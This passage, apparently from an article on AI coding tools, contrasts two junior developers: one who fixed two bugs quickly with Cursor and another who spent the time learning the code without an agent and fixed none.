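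One junior fixed two of the bugs in seven minutes, credited Cursor, and admitted to usually looking at Instagram while an agent works. Another spent the full 30 minutes, mostly asking how the code and its framework worked, and fixed none of the bugs. That junior avoids giving work to agents so early in a career, because "I might not be faster next time", but thought afterwards that using the agent more would have been better.
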